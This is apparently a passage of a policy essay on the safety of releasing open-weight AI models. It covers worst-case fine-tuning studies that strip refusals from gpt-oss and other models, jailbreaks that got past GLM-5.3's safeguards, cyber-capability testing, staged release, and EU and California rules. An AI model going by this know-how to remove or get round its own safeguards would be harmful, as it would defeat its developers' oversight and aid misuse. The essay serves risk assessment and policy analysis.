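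For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it a mixture of public and internal datasets. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the company had another of its models, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had hacking tools and a web browser, but it couldn't visit sites that published the solutions.

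They then compared the modified model with the closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, and for hacking they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

### What the tests found

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that rarely appears in papers, and did worse on the other three tests. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. Kimi K2 did about as well as the modified gpt-oss on practical knowledge, and DeepSeek R1 was only slightly behind it at finding errors in protocols. The modified gpt-oss was clearly better than all three open models it was compared with on one test, which used 52 protocols that experts had written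 based on their own laboratory work and that were unavailable online. It was still worse than experts at debugging protocols.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models, so their comparison underestimates what an attacker could already do with them. This makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous, so their finding that it adds only a small risk is easier to believe.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, took part in four further tests. The modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so the comparison was already out of date when OpenAI published it.

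Retraining hardly helped with hacking. The model's scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts to reach 75% success on the professional challenges. Someone searching source code for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but an attack on a live system would probably attract attention first.

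The study also produced the evidence against OpenAI's data filtering. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It had not done this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. Once both models had the same training to remove refusals, they did about equally well in biology, so the halving seems to have achieved little. This is only weak evidence about thorough filters like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because those remove nearly all the dangerous documents rather than half of the biology text.

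OpenAI concluded that the added risk was small and published the weights in August 2025. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the decision relied on a standard that keeps changing and an internal framework, with no outside oversight. SecureBio helped run tests and the evaluation group METR gave feedback, but OpenAI made the decision alone. Özcan and colleagues also note that hundreds of versions without refusals have appeared since, though this doesn't count against the study, which assumed that people would make them.

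### Why the real worst case may be worse

A developer can only measure the worst result it manages to produce. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Their hacking data, for example, included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Several of their scores have margins of error of a few points, which matters when two models have similar scores.

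This problem gets worse over time for open weights, because a person who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can retrain it in 2027 with better data and methods. An open-weight developer therefore has to allow for future techniques before it publishes a model. A model that ends up just below a capability threshold after a few weeks of retraining doesn't leave enough margin for those techniques.

The developer also has a reason to stop testing once the results are good. Giving outside testers full access, which the UK AI Security Institute recommends for open releases, helps if they can retrain the model themselves and have enough time and computing power to do it well.

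### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, on 15 July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do with weapons and hacking without safeguards. In a longer account two weeks later, Thinking Machines described evidence from internal tests, outside tests and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities.

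The internal tests covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, and whether the model could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered ordinary misuse, including when the model acted as an agent with tools. A third set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. On all of these tests, Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

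Four organisations tested the model before release. FAR.AI tried to get it to give dangerous help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI's work is the most relevant to whether a closed developer's classifiers would have been needed.

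Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is plausible for hacking, because attackers already had a better open-weight model in GLM-5.2, released a month earlier. In the company's own comparison, Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an agentic coding test, while GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%.

The company rightly treats such a finding as "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its openness to customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Accessibility can matter even when ability doesn't increase, because if a small model matches the dangerous abilities of a large one, more people can use them and the expected number of attempts to cause harm rises. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives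 a minimum of 180 gigabytes of graphics memory for the smaller model's compressed version, compared with 600 for Inkling's, and says that one high-end chip can run it.

In November, the company launched a successor as a hosted service. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it planned to release the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished. Testing before release is the right order, but a week leaves little time to investigate a worrying result.

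Tests of a hosted model can't replace a worst-case test. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and judges the remaining risk acceptable for deploying Muse Spark within the Meta AI service. Meta controls that service, so the judgement can't by itself justify publishing the weights of a later version. Outsiders can test a model after release, as Anthropic did when it removed GLM-5.3's refusals, but by then the result can't affect the decision to publish.

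### Marginal risk and its baselines

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on a comparison with models people could already download. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model that gives instructions for making a poison adds little risk if people can find the same instructions with a search engine in a minute, but it may add a lot if it can also work out why someone's first attempt failed.

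Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for judging the marginal risk of open models. It covers existing risk, existing defences and how easily people could defend against new risks. They found that the research at the time was too thin to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also considered marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights, and advised the government to monitor open models for now instead of restricting them.

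The marginal risk of a release depends on the baseline it is compared with. One baseline is the best existing open-weight models, which attackers can modify and use in private. Another is all existing tools, including search engines, textbooks and closed models. Suppose the expected harm from a group of attackers is 30 units a year with existing open models, 50 if they can also use a closed model with a known jailbreak, and 55 after a new open release. The marginal risk is then 25 units a year against the first baseline and 5 against the second.

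The second figure may not last. If the closed developer blocks the jailbreak a month later, harm would fall back to 30 units without the new release but could stay near 55 with it.

A closed model also belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get help from it. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what a jailbreak could achieve. The public never had that version, so using it as the baseline overstates what people could already do. The comparison works better as a test of whether the modified gpt-oss reached an absolute threshold. Because o3 was below the High threshold and the modified gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3, the modified model was probably below the threshold too.

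### The ratchet objection

Even if each release adds very little risk, a series of releases can add a great deal. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Suppose existing open models lead to 10 units of expected harm a year, and every developer follows the rule that a release may raise the current level by no more than 10%. A new model comes out each month and raises the level by the full 10%.

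| Release | Total expected harm | Added by this release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | | |
| 1 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 16.1 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 8 | 21.4 | 1.9 | 114% |
| 24 | 98.5 | 9.0 | 885% |

All 24 releases pass, yet the total is almost ten times as high after two years and would keep rising. A stricter allowance only delays this. At 5% per release, the total would reach the same level in just under four years.

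The baseline has risen considerably. In August 2025, neither o3 nor the modified gpt-oss could get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. When Thinking Machines compared Inkling with existing open models in July 2026, those models included GLM-5.2, which had got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's 32-step attack. The exercises differ, so the scores aren't comparable, but a model could clearly have more dangerous abilities in 2026 than a year earlier and still be found to add no material risk. A company's own releases can also become part of the baseline. Thinking Machines published Inkling-Small 15 days after Inkling and included Inkling among the models it compared it with.

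Inkling was weaker than GLM-5.2, so this doesn't show that it increased the total risk. The objection applies to models that raise the baseline, and to a rule that permits each of them because the increase is small.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the moving baseline can answer that withholding a model achieves nothing when people can already download an equivalent one. This is a good argument for releasing true duplicates, as long as they are equally cheap and easy to use. It doesn't justify releasing a model that is slightly more dangerous than the last, which is how the total rises in the example. It also becomes circular when two developers are about to publish similar models and each assumes the other will go first.

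Defences may improve as well. If better security cut the expected harm by a tenth each month, the first release in the example would raise the total from 10 to 11 units and the improvement would bring it back to 9.9. The total would not keep growing, however many releases followed. Whether defences improve this quickly probably depends on the field. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. A developer that relies on this argument should have evidence that defenders are keeping up with the particular danger its model poses.

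Another answer is to fix the baseline, so that developers would compare every new model with the tools available on a set date and count everything released since then as an increase. If the limit were 50% above the starting level, the fifth release in the table would fail and the total would stop at 14.6 units. But someone has to choose the date, and developers may not all follow the rule. If one company publishes the fifth model anyway, the others have to hold back equivalent models even though people can already get one. The public then loses the benefits of more choice for very little extra safety.

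An absolute ceiling does not need a starting date. A developer would not publish any model whose dangerous ability, tested with its safeguards removed, exceeds a certain level, whatever else is available. With a ceiling of 20 units, the eighth release would fail. Companies that publish weights sometimes hold back stronger models. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

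Setting the ceiling is hard because most tests measure harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. The ceiling's wording can also reintroduce the moving baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on "meaningful counterfactual uplift" to novices, meaning help beyond what they would have had otherwise. If they would otherwise have had last month's best open model, the threshold rises with every release. To be absolute, the threshold has to specify which tools novices are assumed to have, for example a search engine and no AI model.

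An absolute ceiling and a marginal test work reasonably well together. A developer can use the marginal test to decide how much care a release needs until it reaches the ceiling, where even small increases become unacceptable. The hard case is a release that duplicates a model someone else has already published above the ceiling. It adds little ability but may still be cheaper to run, easier to adapt or easier to find.

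### When a rival publishes first

Some companies have written the moving baseline into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

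Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision. The company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It said it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Meta's February 2025 framework made the comparison part of the threshold. It reserved the highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, which excludes a model if a rival's model already makes that outcome possible.

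There are good reasons for such provisions. A safeguard that no longer prevents any harm still inconveniences legitimate users, and a company that keeps it may lose customers to a less careful rival. But the provisions also weaken a benchmark based on the leading developers. If the leaders loosen their safeguards whenever someone publishes a comparable model without them, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions limit this if someone outside the company can check whether it has met them.

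The *Edwards* test from British safety law is a better guide. Under it, a competitor's conduct matters only if it changes how much risk the safeguard would remove. This test can be demanding. Kimi K3, for example, was much worse at hacking than the best American models. Its release gave those models' developers little reason to loosen their cyber safeguards, which still kept attackers from getting abilities that K3 didn't provide.

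The argument became stronger when AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5. A developer whose closed model is no better than Mythos 5 at hacking could now say that its cyber safeguards keep less from a well-equipped attacker. Those safeguards would still stop people who can't run a model as large as K3.1 Pro, and the comparison doesn't extend to biology. If attacks increased, the developer could also reverse a decision to relax its classifiers, but not a decision to publish its own weights.

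## Staged release and measures after release

In a staged release, a developer learns from more limited access to a model before publishing the weights, which it can't take back. Casper and colleagues favour this approach because a developer that discovers an unexpected use before publication can still change its safeguards or plans. After publication, it can rely only on licences, takedown requests and tools for tracing copies.

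### The steps between closed and open

| Step | What the developer learns | What it can still reverse | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | What experts can do with the model | All access | Full secrecy, since a partner may leak access |
| Monitored hosted access | How the public uses and misuses the model | All access, and it can patch flaws | The chance to choose each user |
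| Hosted fine-tuning | How customers change the model, and how easily its refusals wear off | All access, including to the customers' versions | Some control over how the model behaves |
| Gated download | Who asked for the weights, and what reason they gave | Future downloads from its own page | Classifiers, monitoring and withdrawal |
| Public weights | What users choose to report | Almost nothing | Knowledge of who has a copy |

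The biggest loss of control comes with the gated download, where people apply for the weights and the developer approves them one by one. Unlike users of a hosted model, everyone approved receives the whole file and can repost it, so a gated download is safe only if every recipient can be trusted to guard the weights. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers.

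Hosted fine-tuning is the closest a developer can come to rehearsing an open release. A closed developer can screen its customers' training data for harmful material, but Casper and colleagues point out that a developer preparing to publish the weights would usually not want to, because it needs to see realistic misuse. It can watch customers train away the model's refusals and still delete the fine-tuned models.

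A trial without incidents is weak evidence that a model is safe to publish. Someone who plans to misuse the model and knows that its weights will be public in a month has good reason to wait rather than experiment on a service that keeps records, so the trial reveals more about careless users than about patient attackers.

Thinking Machines points out that outsiders need capable models to build defences, but wider access also lets more people misuse those models. Its answer is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. Under this approach, a developer that holds a model back can reconsider when defences improve.

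### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that late in training the model's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and would meanwhile give selected security partners access in controlled environments.

Partners had already used Z.ai's models to look for flaws in real software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together with Z.ai, they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.

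Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during the delay. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article republished by ChinaTechNews, describes a limited release to trusted partners. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists access through paid subscriptions and an API. Both could be right, because KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai limited only the most sensitive cyber functions to partners and verified users.

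The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to *GLM-5.3*, a post by the Italian technology company noze. Some other accounts give 28 August, so the delay lasted 11 to 14 days.

It is unclear what Z.ai did to harden the model in that time. The model card gives detailed scores for coding and hacking but describes no safety tests or new safeguards. Z.ai may have done work that it didn't publish, but when Anthropic tested the public weights in September, simple techniques still got past the safeguards most of the time. Nobody outside Z.ai can tell whether the delay made any difference, because the company hasn't published results from before and after it. An open-weight developer that wants credit for hardening a model should run the same refusal and tampering tests before and after the delay and publish the results.

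There seems to be no public report of a real attack that used GLM-5.3. The attacks AsiaOne describes took place in simulations run by the security firm Irregular. But attackers have shown interest in similar tools. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language hacker forums were discussing the previous model, GLM-5.2, soon after its release in June. Axios also reported that, in the week of the GLM-5.3 announcement, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

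The lack of known attacks is only slightly reassuring. Z.ai has no records of what people do with private copies, and a victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used. The weights have also been public only since late August.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that the company announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to trusted defenders so that they could find flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. The programme turned up more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

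Both companies started with vetted partners, but only Z.ai set an end date for its restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary, unlike the registration that Anthropic and OpenAI still require from organisations that want their most capable hacking models. Anthropic can also correct mistakes, as it did when it shut out the contractors who had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

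Even so, Anthropic couldn't control how long the defenders' head start would last. It ended about 20 weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found had similar abilities. This is in line with the gap of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in July between closed and open models.

A closed developer's restrictions therefore fully protect the public only until someone publishes a comparable model. The open-weight developer closest to the frontier largely decides when that happens. Z.ai's delay made up less than a tenth of the 20 weeks, but Z.ai could have extended everyone's head start by waiting longer, at least until another developer published an equally capable model.

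### What a delay buys

A head start helps only if defenders can fix flaws in that time. Someone has to find a flaw, check that it is real, write a fix and distribute it, and then users have to install it. AI models have greatly sped up finding flaws, but the later steps still depend heavily on people, who may have far more reports than they can handle.

Checking alone can take a lot of work. noze's earlier post, *GLM-5.3* (2026), cites the paper behind CyberGym, a test of how well models find software flaws. The models in that study caused 759 crashes, but after sorting through them by hand, the researchers confirmed only 9 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

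On 18 August, a week before Z.ai released the weights, noze found that Z.ai's public list of findings disclosed 53 of the 2,436 vulnerabilities, or about 2%. Z.ai was keeping the details of the rest private under embargo. Some of those may already have had fixes, so the figure doesn't measure how fast defenders patch. But security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and two weeks is short by that standard.

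A hypothetical example shows how much the length of the delay matters. Suppose a fix is ready on the first day and half of the machines still at risk install it every 30 days. After 11 days, 22% of the machines would be safe, compared with 96% after 20 weeks. The real figures would probably be lower, since fixes are rarely ready on the first day and some old devices never get them.

Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, as GLM-5.3 did to build its Firefox exploits. Chmura similarly expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase after Mythos, because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. If a developer releases a strong model just after defenders have published a large batch of fixes, attackers get the fixes and a model that can help exploit the flaws at the same time. It would be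 safer to set the release date by how many users have installed the most important fixes than by the calendar.

Delays may also become shorter or less useful as open models catch up faster. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the smaller gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

Some critics think restricting access is the wrong priority. A commentary on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that everyone will eventually be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments focus on improving cybersecurity. That is sensible advice, but better security takes time to build, and holding back a model for a few months gives defenders some of that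 time.

### Keeping part of the model on the server

A developer could try to share most of a model while keeping enough of it to stay in control. In split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and sends the intermediate results to the developer's server, which runs the others. The developer could ban a user, or withdraw the model, by refusing to run the layers it kept.

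Split deployment is impractical today for two main reasons. The first is speed. Language models produce one token at a time, and the two computers have to communicate for each token. If every exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 seconds longer. Casper and colleagues consider some delay of this kind unavoidable.

The second is that an attacker may be able to rebuild the missing layers, for example by training replacements to imitate the server's output. Attackers can easily do this for small hidden parts of small models. Researchers don't yet understand how the effort required grows with the size of the model or the share kept private. If rebuilding took little effort, the developer would in effect have published all the weights. If the developer kept enough layers private to prevent this, users would still depend on its server, which many people choose open weights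 to avoid.

Casper and colleagues discuss two other ways to keep control of a model, neither of which is ready for large models. A developer could lock the model to secure chips so that it won't run on anything else, but users would need specialised hardware. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form and remain the only one able to encrypt users' requests for it, so that nobody could use the model without the developer. This relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. Current tools can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

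### Licences

Once the weights are public, a licence can still influence companies that have a reputation and assets to protect. According to noze, the GLM-5.3 licence is almost the same as the permissive MIT licence, except that it requires some companies to pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. This applies to companies that sell access to the model and whose group has more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months.

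Z.ai's review could replace a small part of monitoring. If Z.ai made screening and logging a condition of passing, criminals who rented GLM-5.3 from one of the largest cloud companies would face some of the checks used on closed services. But Z.ai alone decides what the review covers, and the review doesn't apply to smaller hosts, private users or GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version under the ordinary MIT licence. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times.

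### Takedowns

The closest a developer can come to withdrawing a released model is to ask platforms such as Hugging Face to remove other people's copies as well as the developer's own files. This makes the model harder to find, which may put off casual users.

Takedowns quickly get harder as a model spreads. By 2 September, about a week after the release, people had downloaded one set of compressed copies of GLM-5.3 74,544 times. (Compression reduces the memory a model needs, usually with some loss of quality.) The model's Hugging Face page later listed 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to find rule-breaking models among the huge number they host. People who keep copies on private servers or share them over file-sharing networks may ignore takedown requests.

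### Watermarks and tracing

Watermarks could help platforms recognise a model after someone has renamed or altered it. Some methods mark the text as the model produces it, but they depend on special software that anyone running the model can turn off. Others put the mark in the weights, either as a small pattern in the numbers or as an unusual response to a secret prompt. These marks are harder to remove, but making them strong enough to survive changes to the model also makes them harder to hide.

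Researchers can also trace a model that has no watermark. Casper and colleagues describe methods that compare the weights of many models and reconstruct which ones descend from which. Statistical tests can check whether two models had separate origins. A developer could use these methods to find altered copies on public platforms, and then ask for their removal or enforce its licence.

Tracing replaces very little of what monitoring does on a closed service. It can show that someone has published a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, but not who is using it or for what. Investigators also need the model's weights, or at least a way to query it, and they have neither when a criminal runs a private copy.

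A related method, proof of training, lets a developer use cryptography to show that it trained a model by a particular process. This protects people who download the model against others in the supply chain. A bank, for example, could check where a model came from before relying on it, but an attacker has no reason to ask for such a proof.

### Help for defenders

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 together with OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities, and a programme that lets maintainers of open-source software have their projects scanned. It also opened a website for disclosing flaws. Once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it, even with a private copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests. No licence or takedown can achieve that. Scanning and disclosure don't let Z.ai detect or stop an attack, however. In the formula for residual risk, repairing flaws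 lowers the added harm *h* rather than the chance *d* that an attacker defeats the safeguards.

Open weights can help defenders when closed models refuse. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. A closed developer could have helped by exempting Hugging Face from its classifiers, but someone responding to an attack may not have time to apply for an exemption.

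This kind of help works best for software. A developer worried about biological weapons has no equivalent of OpenVuln, and a delay of a few weeks would do little to prepare hospitals or vaccine makers.

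## What laws, codes and developers' own policies ask of open releases

European Union law holds open-weight and closed models to the same general standard of acceptable risk and lets developers choose how to meet it. California requires the same disclosures from both and sets no limit on risk. The US federal government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. Developers' own policies vary even more, and many companies say little about when a model would be too dangerous to publish.

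### The EU's open-source exemption

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act sets four basic duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, provide information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties don't apply to developers that release the weights under a free and open-source licence and publish information on the model's architecture and use. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

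The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* says that licences don't qualify for the exemptions if they allow only research or non-commercial use, or require extra permission once a service has a certain number of users. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 might fail for a similar reason, because it makes the largest hosting companies pass a security review first. A developer might therefore lose the exemption by including a clause that could improve safety.

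The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced abilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. A hypothetical model with 700 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time and learns from 15 trillion tokens would need

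6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a third of the threshold. A very large open-weight model can therefore fall below it. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, warns that compute thresholds can miss efficient but dangerous models. The Commission can deal with this by designating such a model itself, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

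Under the EU AI Act, developers of systemic-risk models have the same extra duties whether or not they publish the weights. They must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. People who modify a model usually have no such duties, because the European Commission treats them as its provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

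The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but developers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers began.

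According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A recall could remove an open-weight model's official downloads and hosted versions, but not private copies.

### What the Code of Practice requires before release

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), details how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. A company that doesn't sign it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

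Signatories may release a systemic-risk model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Their safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and harmful fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The Code's examples include filtering the training data, training refusals, screening inputs and outputs, and keeping the weights private at first. No single example is compulsory, so an open-weight developer doesn't breach the Code just because it can't run a classifier on downloaded copies. However, it can't rely on refusals that anyone could easily remove.

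The Code's rules on testing have much the same effect. Testers must be at least as good as likely attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and the Code lists fine-tuning among the methods. They must also consider whether the safeguards will become less effective later. For a model whose weights will soon be public, these rules come close to requiring worst-case testing. Signatories normally need independent outside testers as well. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only 11 to 14 days, though it may have started testing earlier.

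On paper, the Code sets the safeguard benchmark at the leaders' level or higher. It defines best practice as the most effective methods accepted at the time among developers of systemic-risk models, and the state of the art as going beyond that. Signatories will often need the state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A signatory may also replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, much as a British employer may. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that may influence expectations worldwide.

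The weak point is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the main dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, it must define measurable levels of model ability and justify them to the EU's AI Office. Two companies could still get the same test results for the same model and disagree about whether to publish it.

Signatories to the Code must keep looking for misuse after release. An open-weight developer can follow some of the Code's suggestions, such as searching public forums, software repositories and known malware, but it can't read users' conversations. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, so an open-weight developer may never learn of a breach it would have to report.

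### When the duty to protect the weights ends

The Code's security rules require signatories to protect their models against insiders and capable outside groups, such as one with the equivalent of ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million for a single operation. Signatories must keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt them, limit who can reach them and vet staff with access. These duties end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The rules cover theft and unauthorised release, so a developer doesn't violate them by publishing its own weights.

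The final Code's security rules do not address the risks of weights once they are public, a gap De Gregorio criticised in an earlier draft. The Code instead deals with those risks through the developer's decision about whether the release is acceptable. The main difficulty is that a developer could set its criteria for that decision too low.

The Code also exempts a model from the security rules if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free alternative. But it means a single open release can lower the security requirement for many other models. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, weaker closed models became eligible for the exemption, regardless of how safe K3.1 Pro was.

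The exemption doesn't specify whether a model must be inferior in every respect. A closed model could be worse than K3.1 Pro at hacking but better at virology. Someone who stole it would gain abilities that aren't freely available, so the exemption should apply only to models that are inferior in every dangerous field.

The Code is stricter about when developers may reduce their testing. A developer needs no outside testers for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to assess it fully, and access to the weights alone is not enough. A company therefore can't justify less testing just by pointing to a careless rival's model. However, the Code allows small increases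 in ability that don't materially raise the risk, and these could add up if companies kept choosing newer reference models.

### California's disclosure rules

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they secure "unreleased model weights". As in the EU, this security requirement doesn't cover weights the developer has published.

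Publishing weights counts as deploying a model under California's SB 53, because the law defines deployment to include giving others a model to modify or copy. A large developer must therefore publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time of an open release, just as it would when launching a closed service. These duties don't forbid a release that the assessment shows to be dangerous. The developer's framework must describe how it uses "industry-consensus best practices", but the law doesn't define those practices. According to a press release from the California State Senate, SB 53 turns voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law to create a level playing field.

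An earlier version of the California law, as amended in the State Assembly, would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident. This would have shown an important difference between open and closed releases, because a developer that had published its weights would have had to disclose that it couldn't shut down downloaded copies. The enacted law doesn't require this disclosure.

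The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't exclude dangerous information merely because a rival's chatbot already provides it. In effect, the law compares a model with a fixed baseline of search engines and textbooks, so successive open releases can't raise the amount of AI help that the law ignores.

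SB 53 covers the cyber risks of open-weight models less well. It counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An attack in which a criminal directs a downloaded model step by step seems to fall outside this part of the definition, however much the model helps.

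The law may not cover many open-weight developers. The hypothetical 700-billion-parameter model would need about 28 times as much training compute to be covered. A startup that trained a covered model would have to publish a basic report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. It would have to publish a safety framework and its risk assessments only if its revenue exceeded $500 million. The legislature found that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need more legislation.

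New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is a similar transparency law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

### Federal reviews and export controls

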